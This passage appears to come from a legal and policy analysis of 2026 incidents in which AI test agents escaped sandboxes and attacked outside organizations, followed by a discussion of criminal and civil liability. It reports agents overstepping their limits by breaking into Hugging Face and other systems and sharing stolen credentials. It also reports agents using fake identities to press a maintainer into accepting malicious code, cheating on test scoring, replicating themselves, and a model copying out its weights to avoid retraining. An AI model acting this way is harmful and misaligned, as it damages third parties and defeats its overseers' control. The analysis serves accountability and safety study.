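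Anthropic also sees a possible trend toward better behavior in newer models, but acknowledges that three incidents with three different tasks are weak evidence for it.

### Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute

On August 5, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had hacked another organization during a capture-the-flag test. According to CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by its testing partner, Irregular, and said the model had exploited a flaw in a third-party service. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites a person familiar with the matter who said the model had also changed the hacked company's internal systems. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta questioning its containment, its monitoring and how it authorizes tests with reduced safeguards. Anthropic,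 which also used Irregular, instead described the error as a misunderstanding between the two companies and said it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its own.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' hacking filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Two of the actions came from a single run with GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 from Mythos 5, so about 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs involved such actions.

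In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code, but a maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, though it said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone because it assumed that models with safety training did not need the instruction. Errors in some prompts also led agents to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. But agents acted the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so bad prompts do not fully explain the behavior. AISI admits that it accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. The actions began on July 25, four days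 after OpenAI's public disclosure.

### The cases compared

| Case | How models reached the internet | Earlier warning | Instructions | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents broke through the isolation | Several from May on, including the June 27 alert and the break-in found on July 5 | Use only the specified flaw | Control of some Hugging Face systems; theft of credentials, code and private data |
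| Anthropic | Connection open by mistake | None reported | This is a simulation without internet access | Break-ins at three organizations; database access; malicious program on 15 systems |
| Meta | Connection open by mistake | None reported | Solve a capture-the-flag challenge | Break-in at one organization; reported changes to its systems |
| AISI | Access on by choice | OpenAI's disclosure four days earlier | Solve a hacking challenge; no ban on approaching outsiders | None found, after attempts to deceive people and plant malicious code |

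The amount of damage does not reliably show how careful each organization had been. OpenAI gave the clearest instructions and had a real barrier in place, but it also had the most warning, and its agents did the most damage. Anthropic's instructions were false, though nothing in its account suggests anyone there knew this. AISI knowingly took the risk of an open connection and may have caused no harm, partly because a maintainer was paying attention.

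### Why these were not worms

None of the models is known to have copied itself to an outside computer. Anthropic says that Claude did not copy its own weights out or deliberately try to escape in any of its three incidents.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers and controlled Hugging Face's servers remotely. At about 01:30 on July 12, many of them, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and the attack then faded. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut the agents down. By contrast, switching off the MIT machine from which Morris released his worm would not have stopped the copies already running elsewhere.

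Information spread from agent to agent through a message board. Agents that found the board got stolen credentials and working methods from it, and more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active there during the attack joined in. But OpenAI had launched all of them, and the spread of information created no new agents.

Some of this information also remained after the agents that produced it had stopped. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys and code from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator control of the package service, which led to much wider access to OpenAI's research systems. In AISI's test, later agents also found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so cleaning up after such an incident involves more than stopping the agents.

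### How close models are to copying themselves

*RepliBench*, a 2025 benchmark, divided autonomous replication into 86 tasks, such as obtaining computing resources and copying weights out of a lightly secured system. The five models it tested could rent cloud computers and write self-spreading programs. They struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last, and the study concluded that they posed no credible threat of self-replication. The benchmark tested the steps separately, so it could not show whether a model would complete them all in sequence.

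Models' success rate on simplified tasks that test their ability to replicate across computers, a subject covered in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. These figures come from *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), the full account of Palisade Research's May 2026 study.

Air and colleagues tested the whole sequence, following each run through four steps for the break-in and four for the copying. They counted a run as a success only when the new copy answered requests. The published success rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. With refusals included, Claude Opus 4.6's rate drops from 81 to 73 percent (29 of 40 runs) and GPT-5.4's from 33 to 15 percent (12 of 82). Excluding refusals makes sense for measuring ability, but the lower figures are more useful for judging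 how likely a model is to spread when someone orders it to.

Installing a working copy was harder for Anthropic's models than breaking into these easy targets. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, gained full control of the target in all 36 runs but produced a working copy in only two. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, usually did both.

One version of Qwen succeeded in 19 percent of attempts from the original machine, 9 percent from the first copy and 6 percent from the second, again without refusals. Each stage had a different flaw to exploit, so the decline does not prove that the copies were less capable. In a harder variant, where each new copy had to launch the next attack without help from the researchers' software, 2 of 32 runs (6 percent) produced a working copy.

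Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. If every copy makes one attempt an hour and a fraction *p* of the attempts succeed, the number of copies grows by a factor of 1 + *p* each hour and doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + *p*) hours. Doubling takes about 12 hours when *p* is 0.06 and just under two and a half hours when *p* is 0.33, the highest success rate for any Qwen model, compared with 37 minutes for the Code Red worm.

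Even the slower rate would require a fresh, suitable target for every attempt, which is unrealistic for now. Few internet-facing servers have the graphics processors these models need. Air and colleagues gave each agent its target's address, and they think finding such servers would probably be the main bottleneck in the wild. But they did not train any model for the task, and they expect capable models to need less hardware over time.

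All of these agents had orders to copy themselves. The evidence on what models do without orders is mixed. According to Air and colleagues, over half of the models in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* tried to replicate under operational pressure, but those agents already had access to the machines. AISI reported no spontaneous attempts in its tests. In another experiment, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to obey harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in the control condition.

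OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's defended systems but did not install themselves there, while Palisade's agents installed working models only on undefended test machines. An agent that could both break into defended systems and install a model on them would not need its own weights, because it could spread Qwen instead, as Opus 4.6 did. In some runs, Opus 4.6 downloaded the public weights from Hugging Face without anyone suggesting it.

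## Whether a developer or evaluator commits a crime when its test agent breaks in

OpenAI's agents used other people's credentials to get into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its servers and copied private data. If a person had done this on purpose, it would almost certainly have been a federal crime. But to convict anyone under the CFAA, prosecutors must prove what a person intended or knew, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted the break-in. As of October 13, 2026, prosecutors had filed no criminal charges against the company (Mills, 2026, *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*).

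### Replacing "AI agent" with "employee"

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested to a Senate subcommittee on September 30 that it replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on what happened at OpenAI in July and August. The result, he said in remarks that Johnson quotes, "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". The confession would come from the agents' written reasoning. An employee who wrote that she had permission to attack only the test server, and then attacked Hugging Face, would have left written evidence that she knew the second attack was unauthorized.

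Not everything the agents did would be a crime under this test. Mills cites *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, a 2022 appeals court decision under which collecting public data without getting past a login or similar barrier is generally not unauthorized access. An employee who only read public web pages during a closed evaluation would have broken the evaluation's rules but probably not the law.

A bigger difficulty is that an employee, unlike the agent in the real case, is a person who can form an intent and commit a crime. If she commits one, her employer is often guilty too, because under federal law a company is criminally responsible for crimes that employees commit in the course of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit, even against its instructions. Ohm seems to accept that the real case is harder. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that he told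 the senators that criminal law has a place, but that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws. His test is therefore better evidence of a gap in the law than of a crime by OpenAI.

Even if the agents had been human employees, OpenAI might have had a defense. The outside investigators thought that most of the agents were trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat. An employee who broke into another company to cheat on her employer's safety test would arguably be working against her employer. A prosecutor could reply that she was trying to finish her assigned work, and that courts require little proof of benefit to the employer.

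Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, Tucker (2026) reports that Kiran Raj, another former senior official there, called it "a pretty big stretch" to say that the companies had intended the hacks. Raj added that even if an agent acts intentionally, its intention will be hard to attribute to the company. Bailey and Raj seem right about a break-in that nobody ordered or expected, but their view is weaker if someone at the company knew that a break-in was coming.

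### The agent as a tool

The forbidden act is easier to prove against an evaluator than the required mental state. Morris was convicted for what his worm did, though he did not personally enter each computer. A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 2, also punishes anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a crime if he or another person did it directly. Under a similar old rule, someone who sends a child to steal is guilty of the theft. A person who tells an agent to break into a stranger's server is therefore as guilty as if she had typed the commands herself.

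A tool has no intent that the law can pass on to its user, so a prosecutor who calls the agent a tool has to show that the evaluator herself had the required intent. The prosecutor can't treat the agent's reasoning as the evaluator's. If the evaluator read that reasoning at the time, it may be useful evidence of what she knew when the agent broke in, but not if she first saw it weeks later.

The evaluator intended a break-in, but only into a machine she had permission to attack. In homicide law, a man who shoots at one person and kills another is guilty because his intent carries over to the actual victim. That rule would not make the evaluator guilty, because she had no unlawful intent to carry over. Anthropic's test with Claude Opus 4.7 is a close example, because the fictional target shared its name with a real website. The company's staff did in a sense point the model at that website,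 but they did not know it existed.

A prosecutor also could not easily treat the evaluator as the agent's accomplice. According to a guide on the legal website Just Security, this kind of liability covers people who assist, encourage or conspire with others to commit a crime. It requires another offender, and an AI model can't be one under current law.

### Why a model is not an employee

The same problem affects the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that, in civil cases, the rule applies only if the employee has committed a wrong. An AI agent with no legal duties cannot violate one, so the company is not liable under this rule. The argument is at least as strong in criminal law. A legislature could remove this obstacle by giving AI agents legal duties, but it would still have to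 decide what counts as a model's intent and whether the model's written reasoning is good evidence of it.

For now, a company can be guilty only through its people, and in a large company no single person may know enough. At OpenAI, the warnings of May and June reached different staff, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not have all the information. In *United States v. Bank of New England*, a 1987 case about unreported cash withdrawals, a federal appeals court let the jury add together what different employees knew. Other courts have been wary of this. Even where a court allows it, combined knowledge does not establish intent, because employees who each know one worrying fact have not together decided to enter anyone's computer.

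### Deliberate ignorance and switched-off monitoring

Courts do not let defendants escape liability by deliberately avoiding the truth. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that borrowed the rule from criminal law, the Supreme Court held that defendants are willfully blind only if they believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

Switching off monitoring does not by itself establish willful blindness. *The Model Hacked Its Own Exam* (Saunders) accepts OpenAI's reason for removing filters but objects that it does not justify removing monitoring as well. That is a good criticism of how companies run tests, because someone can watch an agent without holding it back. But an evaluator who leaves monitoring off because she trusts the sandbox does not believe that an escape is highly probable. If she turns it off after an alert so that there will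 be no record of the next one, she meets both conditions for willful blindness.

Willful blindness also substitutes only for knowledge, which may not be enough for the CFAA's access offenses.

### What earlier incidents teach an evaluator

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first organization to have such an incident could say it did not know its agents might behave that way. After several incidents, he argued, another would be at least "knowing".

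Kajunju is right that the industry now knows what agents can do, and there was some evidence before July. ExploitGym's creators, some of whom worked at OpenAI, published a paper on May 11 showing that agents looked for weaknesses other than the ones assigned to them. Seldo reports in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* that GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but 90 did not count because it had used a flaw other than the assigned one. These results made rule-breaking foreseeable, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone foresaw an attack on another company.

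Knowing that agents can break out is also different from knowing that one will. If every run has the same independent probability *p* of attacking an outsider, the chance of at least one attack in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Anthropic's incidents suggest a *p* of about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, the chance of at least one attack is about 4 percent in 1,000 runs and above 99 percent in 141,006, the number Anthropic reviewed. In AISI's test, about 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 involved unsanctioned actions against outsiders. At that rate, ten runs would have about a 90 percent chance of producing at least one such action, although not every such action is a break-in.

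These rates come from particular tasks and particular gaps in containment, so nobody should apply them directly to another laboratory. But they show that harm can be nearly certain over a series of runs even when no single run is likely to cause it. It is doubtful that being nearly certain in this way counts as knowledge in criminal law. A bus company can be almost sure that one of its buses will hit somebody in the next twenty years, but nobody would say that it knowingly ran the person over. Kajunju's argument is strongest for an evaluator who repeats a test that has already gone wrong, with the same model and the same open connection, and weaker for one who has only read about another company's sandbox.

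### Reckless testing

Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor in Los Angeles, told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it can use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". If an agent then caused substantial damage, he said, the department would have to decide whether to make an example of the company.

The worst of these facts fit recklessness better than intent. But the relevant CFAA felony also requires intentional access, and a company that carelessly lets an agent out has not met that requirement. Zweiback's theory would therefore work only under another statute, or if a court stretched "intentional" a long way to cover access that the company had only consciously risked.

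Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the companies to someone who keeps a tiger in an unlocked cage. The owner did not want the tiger to hurt anyone but knew that it could. The comparison explains well why a victim should be able to sue, but it doesn't establish that the owner intentionally committed the tiger's act, as a hacking charge would require.

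### A first escape and a restarted run

Suppose an evaluator checks her sandbox, knows of no earlier escape and starts a hacking test. The agent finds a flaw nobody knew about and breaks into a stranger's server. In a different case, she reads an alert that an agent has reached outside systems, stops the run, and then restarts it without changing anything. The new agent breaks into a stranger's server.

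| Route to liability | First, unforeseen escape | Run restarted after the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Agent as a tool | Supplies the act but no intent | Supplies the act; intent is clear only if she wanted the agent to get out |
| Employer's liability | None, because no employee committed a crime | Only if she committed a crime by restarting the run |
| Willful blindness | No: she suspected nothing | Not needed, because she read the alert |
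| Earlier incidents | None to learn from | Strong evidence that she knew of the risk, and perhaps that she was practically certain |
| Recklessness | No | Very likely, but the CFAA still requires intentional access |

The first evaluator commits no crime under any of these theories. The second might, if the first agent escaped so easily that another escape was practically certain. If that agent escaped only by luck, her conduct is reckless but probably doesn't violate the CFAA.

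OpenAI's restart on July 7 falls between the two cases, because staff had first repaired the flaws they found. People who have just fixed a flaw usually believe the fix works, so it is hard to argue that the staff were practically certain of an escape. The decision to continue after June 27 looks worse, because nobody made comparable repairs then. But the attack on Hugging Face came after the July 7 restart, so a prosecutor would have to address the repairs.

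An evaluator is in a much worse legal position if she sees the agent inside a stranger's system and leaves it running to find out what it does next. She then knows the access is unauthorized and has chosen to let it continue. A prosecutor could argue that she intends every further step, and her research purpose would not rebut that argument.

British prosecutors would also find it difficult to prove knowledge. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, Mishcon de Reya sees a potential gap in the Computer Misuse Act and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real harm should be an offense.

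### Developer, outside evaluator or individual researcher

Saunders writes that the Hugging Face incident has no obvious defendant. The public would naturally blame the developer, which can pay a fine. But the developer is guilty only if prosecutors can connect the crime to a person who acted for it, and it can truthfully say that its teams each knew different things.

An outside evaluator may control the network without knowing much about the model. The developer knows the model but may have to rely on the evaluator's assurance that the network is closed. If they misunderstand each other, as Anthropic and Irregular did, both may lack the knowledge a prosecutor would have to prove. Meta's statement that Irregular misconfigured the test does not establish that Irregular committed a crime, since a misconfiguration is normally a mistake. The evaluator would be at serious risk of criminal liability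 if its staff knew that the connection was open, understood what the model was likely to do with it and let the developer start anyway.

An individual researcher is the only one of the three who can go to prison. Her guilt depends only on her own mental state, so an engineer who built one part of the sandbox isn't criminally liable for what a colleague ignored. The person most at risk is whoever read the alert and decided to continue. At a large company, that may be a fairly junior employee on call, while the executives who set the schedule never saw the alert.

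The CFAA has no separate standard for universities or nonprofits, but a small group may still be easier to prosecute than a large company. One researcher may build the sandbox, write the prompt, receive the alert and restart the run, so a prosecutor can find all the relevant knowledge in one person's messages. She also has less money for lawyers. However, a small group usually has less experience of earlier incidents that a prosecutor could use against it. It also does far fewer runs, so an escape is less likely than at a large company, but its researcher may be more likely to face a charge if one happens. There have been no prosecutions of either, so this is a judgment about how cases work.

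A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable in civil cases but would exempt universities. That exemption would not protect a university researcher from a criminal charge.

### What officials have said

FBI director Kash Patel told Congress in September that the bureau needed to pursue people who created rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". Tucker understood this to mean that the FBI would scrutinize only models built for crime. On that reading, none of the test escapes would qualify. Patel explained that it would be wrong to punish people whose lawful product a criminal had taken and changed. That principle is reasonable, but no criminal had taken OpenAI's agents, which were running in the company's own test.

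Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had no plans to regulate AI, but would investigate "if anyone associated with AI violates criminal law". This doesn't settle whether an escape is a crime. As of September 24, the FBI had not publicly announced any investigation.

President Trump has also signed an executive order, which Mills dates to June 2026, telling prosecutors to prioritize cases in which people use AI to get into computers illegally. Tucker reports that the order cites the CFAA. An executive order can't remove a statute's intent requirement, so this one helps mainly against people who direct an agent at a victim. State officials may act separately. On September 30, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an inquiry into incidents involving OpenAI's agents, though an inquiry may not lead to criminal charges.

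### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the CFAA to create criminal and civil liability for both operators and developers of AI agents. Accounts of its status differ. Hawley's release of October 1, carried by Targeted News Service, says the senators "announced" the legislation, while Graham (2026) wrote the same day, in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, that they had introduced it.

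Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or had reason to know, that their agent could hack. "Had reason to know" is close to negligence, which is seldom enough for a federal crime. It would also be easy to prove that a developer had reason to know if it had run a hacking evaluation, since the evaluation tests whether the model can hack. A developer that skipped the evaluation might still be liable, because it might have had reason to know anyway.

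The standard for operators is less clear. Mills writes that they would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss. The Chinese-language report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes operators who know that their agent will recklessly cause such harm. The difference would decide many cases. An evaluator who restarts a run after an alert could be convicted if "knowingly" applies only to running the agent, but may avoid conviction if it also applies to the harm, much as Morris would have if "intentionally" had covered the damage. Calling an agent reckless is also odd, because recklessness normally means that a person ignored a risk. Before the announcement, Hawley had spoken more simply of reckless design by AI firms and reckless deployment by users.

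None of these accounts mentions an exemption for research. An outside evaluator or a university laboratory that runs another company's model would probably count as an operator. A developer that tests its own model could be both operator and developer. If it deliberately switched off the model's filters for the test, it might have to persuade a court that the sandbox was a reasonable safeguard. A sensible bill would say expressly that a sandbox is a reasonable safeguard for such tests, because otherwise a careful evaluator can't tell whether her ordinary method is lawful.

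According to 葉, the bill would let state attorneys general enforce it as well as the federal one, so a reluctant Justice Department could not block every case. Murphy said executives could face jail. Bailey doubts that such a law would help, since computer crime laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. Congress could meet that objection by creating a crime of reckless release that covers both worms and AI agents.

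### Should an escape be a crime without proof of fault?

Ohm has urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. A criminal version would have some precedent. In 1975 the Supreme Court reinstated the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over food exposed to rodents in a company warehouse, without requiring proof that he intended the violation. His fine was $250. A similar offense for AI tests would punish a developer or evaluator whenever its agent broke into an outside system, regardless of what anyone knew.

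Supporters of strict liability can make a practical case. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, fears that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody responsible. The organization running the test decides how strong the sandbox is and whether anyone watches it, while the victim has no say in either. Requiring proof of intent also gives a company a reason to keep its leaders uninformed, which strict liability would remove.

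But strict liability would treat Anthropic's mistaken belief about a connection, an evaluator's restart after a clear alert, and an unavoidable escape through an unknown flaw as the same crime. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* describes a guilty mind as what separates wrongful acts from innocent ones in most cases. Without that requirement, a conviction would show much less about what the defendant did wrong, and prison would be a harsh penalty for someone who had taken every reasonable precaution.

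Treating every escape as a crime could also make incidents harder to discover. Two of Anthropic's victims had noticed nothing until the company told them. If reporting an escape meant admitting to a crime, evaluators would have a strong reason not to look through old runs. Small groups might stop testing, which would not make the models any less dangerous.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* uses the Morris worm to argue that society should "even welcome" such incidents, because accidents prepare institutions for malicious attacks. The worm's history supports only part of that argument. People did learn from it, but they did so while prosecutors were pursuing its author, so punishment and learning are compatible. The prosecution did limit what Cornell's investigators could learn, since Morris followed his lawyer's advice and would not speak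 to them.

A crime of reckless testing seems a better choice than strict criminal liability. It would cover an evaluator who reads an alert and restarts the run unchanged, but not one whose checked sandbox fails in a way nobody foresaw. Prosecutors would have to prove what somebody knew, which is difficult in a large company, and a recklessness standard could discourage people from writing warnings down. Lawmakers could reduce that problem by requiring evaluators to record alerts and decisions to continue testing. If they want strict liability as well, a modest fine on the organization, reduced for prompt reporting, would be easier to defend than a prison term for a researcher.

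## Civil claims: who pays and who can get a court order

Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for negligence and ask for money or an injunction without proving that anyone at OpenAI committed a crime. But the victim of an escaped experiment may still lose, because negligence law often doesn't cover the kind of loss these escapes cause. Hacking statutes do cover that loss, but they usually require the defendant to have known about the access.

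### What a negligence claim requires

A plaintiff who sues for negligence must prove duty, breach, causation and loss. A duty is a legal obligation to take care not to harm people in the plaintiff's position. In California, everyone owes others ordinary care unless courts make an exception for policy reasons. Developers now know that test agents sometimes attack outsiders, so a court would probably find that they have a duty to prevent at least physical harm.

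Breach means failing to take reasonable care, and pointing out that the whole industry faces the same problem would be a weak defense to negligence. OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri did this in reply to a California lawsuit, saying that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no radios to receive weather warnings. A federal appeals court held the owner responsible even though most tug owners didn't supply radios then. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may have "unduly lagged" in adopting a precaution.

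To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that reasonable care would have prevented the harm and that the harm was a foreseeable kind of result. Showing that care would have prevented the harm may be difficult when an agent escapes through a flaw nobody knew about, because a check for known flaws would not have found it. The plaintiff would need to identify another precaution, such as live monitoring. OpenAI's statement that its current monitoring would have triggered an alert before the breach would help a plaintiff, although courts generally don't accept later safety improvements as proof of earlier carelessness.

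The victim's own mistakes can also reduce the damages it recovers. California juries divide responsibility by percentage, and OpenAI could point out that its agents found working Hugging Face credentials on the open internet.

### Weighing a precaution against the expected loss

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. He compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss it would cause, L. Omitting the precaution is careless if B < P × L. Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so comparing B with the *reduction* in expected loss is more useful.

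Suppose an evaluator plans 500 runs of a hacking test. Anthropic observed about one attack on an outsider per 23,500 runs. At that rate, the chance of at least one attack is about 2 percent. The other numbers in this example are invented, including the $6 million that victims would lose if an attack happened.

| Precaution | Cost | Chance of an attack, before and after | Expected loss avoided | Careless to omit? |
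|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check from inside the sandbox that no outside connection works | $40,000 | 2% → 0.5% | $90,000 | Yes |
| Have people watch every run live, after that check | $400,000 | 0.5% → 0.1% | $24,000 | No |
| Have people watch every run live, after an alert that an agent got out | $400,000 | 20% → 4% | $960,000 | Yes |

After the alert, the evaluator has good reason to think an attack much more likely, while live monitoring costs the same as before. A developer that restarts a test after a warning therefore has to spend more on safety than one with no reason for concern. If it repairs the hole first, as OpenAI did in July, an attack becomes less likely again, and the dispute is over how far a reasonable developer would have trusted the repair.

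Juries seldom do this arithmetic, and the probabilities are mostly guesses. The loss is even harder to estimate for a worm, because a typical leak may cost far less than the average. Suppose each infected machine costs its owner $40, and 99 leaks in 100 stop at 200 machines while the hundredth reaches a million. The 99 cost $8,000 each and the hundredth costs $40 million, so the average is about $408,000. A worm's author who considers only the typical leak would underestimate the expected loss about fiftyfold.

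### Financial loss without physical damage

Even a clearly careless defendant may owe nothing for purely economic loss, meaning financial loss without injury to the plaintiff or damage to its property. In 2015, a natural gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes, and local businesses lost income because their customers had left. The California Supreme Court held in 2019 that the businesses could not recover that income by suing for negligence. One accident can cause financial losses far beyond the people it directly affects, and courts have found no other clear way to limit liability.

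A worm can easily cause losses of this kind. If it shuts down an airline's booking computers, the airline can at least argue that the worm damaged its property. A travel agent who can't book flights and loses a day's commissions can't make that argument if the worm never reached her own computers.

Hugging Face's position is less clear. The agents got into its servers, but most of its costs were probably staff time for investigation and repair. Courts disagree about whether altered or lost data counts as damaged property, and copying data leaves the original intact. Trespass to chattels, an older claim for interference with someone's movable property, does not solve the problem. The defendant must have interfered intentionally, and in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) the California Supreme Court also required damage to the computer system or impairment of its functioning.

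Hugging Face may do better with a contract claim. OpenAI was its customer, and contract law routinely compensates financial loss. But the claim would depend on the terms OpenAI had accepted, including any limits on damages. A victim that had never dealt with the developer has no contract to rely on.

### Explosives, tigers and dogs

Under strict liability, the victim would not have to prove carelessness. Paul Ohm and the Future of Life Institute want lawmakers to impose it on AI developers, but Gabriel Weil has argued that courts could do so themselves by treating the development and use of the most advanced models as abnormally dangerous.

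The idea goes back to *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), an English case about a reservoir that flooded a neighbor's mine. The judges held that a person who brings onto his land something likely to cause harm if it escapes must pay for the damage when it does. American courts apply a narrower rule to activities such as blasting. Under the American Law Institute's current version, the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use.

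Few organizations test AI models for hacking with the safeguards off, so the activity is uncommon, but the other conditions for strict liability are harder to meet. Most of the known harm is stolen data and staff time rather than physical injury. Reasonable care might also have prevented some of the escapes, as Anthropic concedes about its own. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to a chemical that leaked from a railroad car, largely because ordinary care could have prevented the leak. OpenAI's agents broke through a real barrier, which is better evidence that care may not be enough, but OpenAI also had earlier warnings.

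The argument would be stronger for an autonomous replication test that could reach hospitals or power stations, because physical harm would be foreseeable and the evaluator might be unable to recall the copies.

Jack Nelson's tiger comparison suggests a different rule. The owner of a wild animal is strictly liable for the physical harm it does, even if the cage was locked. An AI agent is more like a tiger than like explosives, since it also finds its own way out and picks its own target. But the law treats every tiger as dangerous, while AI models vary, as Anthropic's three incidents showed.

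The traditional rule for dogs seems a better guide. The owner is strictly liable only if she knew, or had reason to know, that this dog was unusually dangerous, for instance because it had already bitten someone. A similar rule for AI would make a developer pay without further proof of carelessness once it knew that a model, or a close relative, had attacked outsiders in an earlier test. Developers replace models every few months, so the rule would have to define "close relative" carefully to prevent them from escaping liability with each new release. The rule would also give developers a reason not to look for earlier attacks, so it would need to cover attacks that a reasonable search would have found.

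Broader strict liability does more than negligence or the dog rule to make an evaluator consider how many tests it needs to run, because the evaluator pays for every escape. A court asks whether the evaluator ran each test carefully, but rarely whether it needed to run so many. The drawback is that much of the benefit of a good test goes to the public, so an evaluator that bears all the losses may run too few.

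### Suing under the hacking statutes

The CFAA lets a person who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue the violator for compensation and an injunction. Its broad definition of loss avoids most of the difficulty of recovering purely economic loss. But the plaintiff must prove every element of the offense, including intentional access. A developer that did not know its agent had escaped can argue, as in a criminal case, that it did not intend the access, though the plaintiff's burden of proof is lighter. Congress also expressly barred CFAA suits over the negligent design of software.

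A worm victim who sues under the CFAA must also show one of five listed harms, usually a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Damage to ten or more computers is not one of them. Only the government can add up losses on different computers from a related course of conduct. If a worm costs thousands of owners a dollar each, its author may face a felony charge, but probably none of the owners could bring a CFAA claim.

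### A model that was never sold

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes its manufacturer strictly liable for defects. It applies only to products put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026, so it does not cover the escapes of that summer.

The directive would also be of little use to a company in Hugging Face's position, because only individuals can claim. It excludes data used professionally and property used exclusively for professional purposes. An individual might have a claim if a worm destroyed their family photographs.

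A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that it neither put the product on the market nor put it into service. OpenAI would meet that test for an internal research model that it runs only in the United States. A developer that used an unsold model commercially in Paris might not, because "putting into service" includes a product's first commercial use in the EU. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale when it was involved in the July attack, but for the test OpenAI had switched off safeguards that were in the version it sold. A defect in the test setup probably would not count as a defect in the product OpenAI sold.

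### LASST v. OpenAI

The first lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack came from a nonprofit that the agents had not attacked. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on September 29, 2026. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CNBC described the suit as apparently the first public case to try to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems.

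LASST alleges that OpenAI broke section 502 of the California Penal Code, the state's anti-hacking law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the nonprofit claims that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's computers without permission or caused others to access them, took or used data, and introduced a "computer contaminant". Samy Kamkar pleaded guilty under the same section to introducing a contaminant after releasing his MySpace worm.

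Under Section 502, the owner or lessee of the affected computer or data can sue, but LASST is neither. It therefore sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows a plaintiff to challenge a business practice on the ground that it violates another law. Since 2004, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property through the practice. LASST says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the attack.

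*California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) is good authority for that theory. The California Supreme Court allowed a doctors' association to sue an insurer after the association's staff spent about 200 to 250 hours responding to the insurer's policy. The court required that the work serve the organization's existing mission and be separate from preparing the lawsuit. OpenAI could argue that LASST exists to give such briefings and would have spent the hours on a similar subject anyway. That is a fair objection, but the doctors' association also existed to help doctors deal with insurers.

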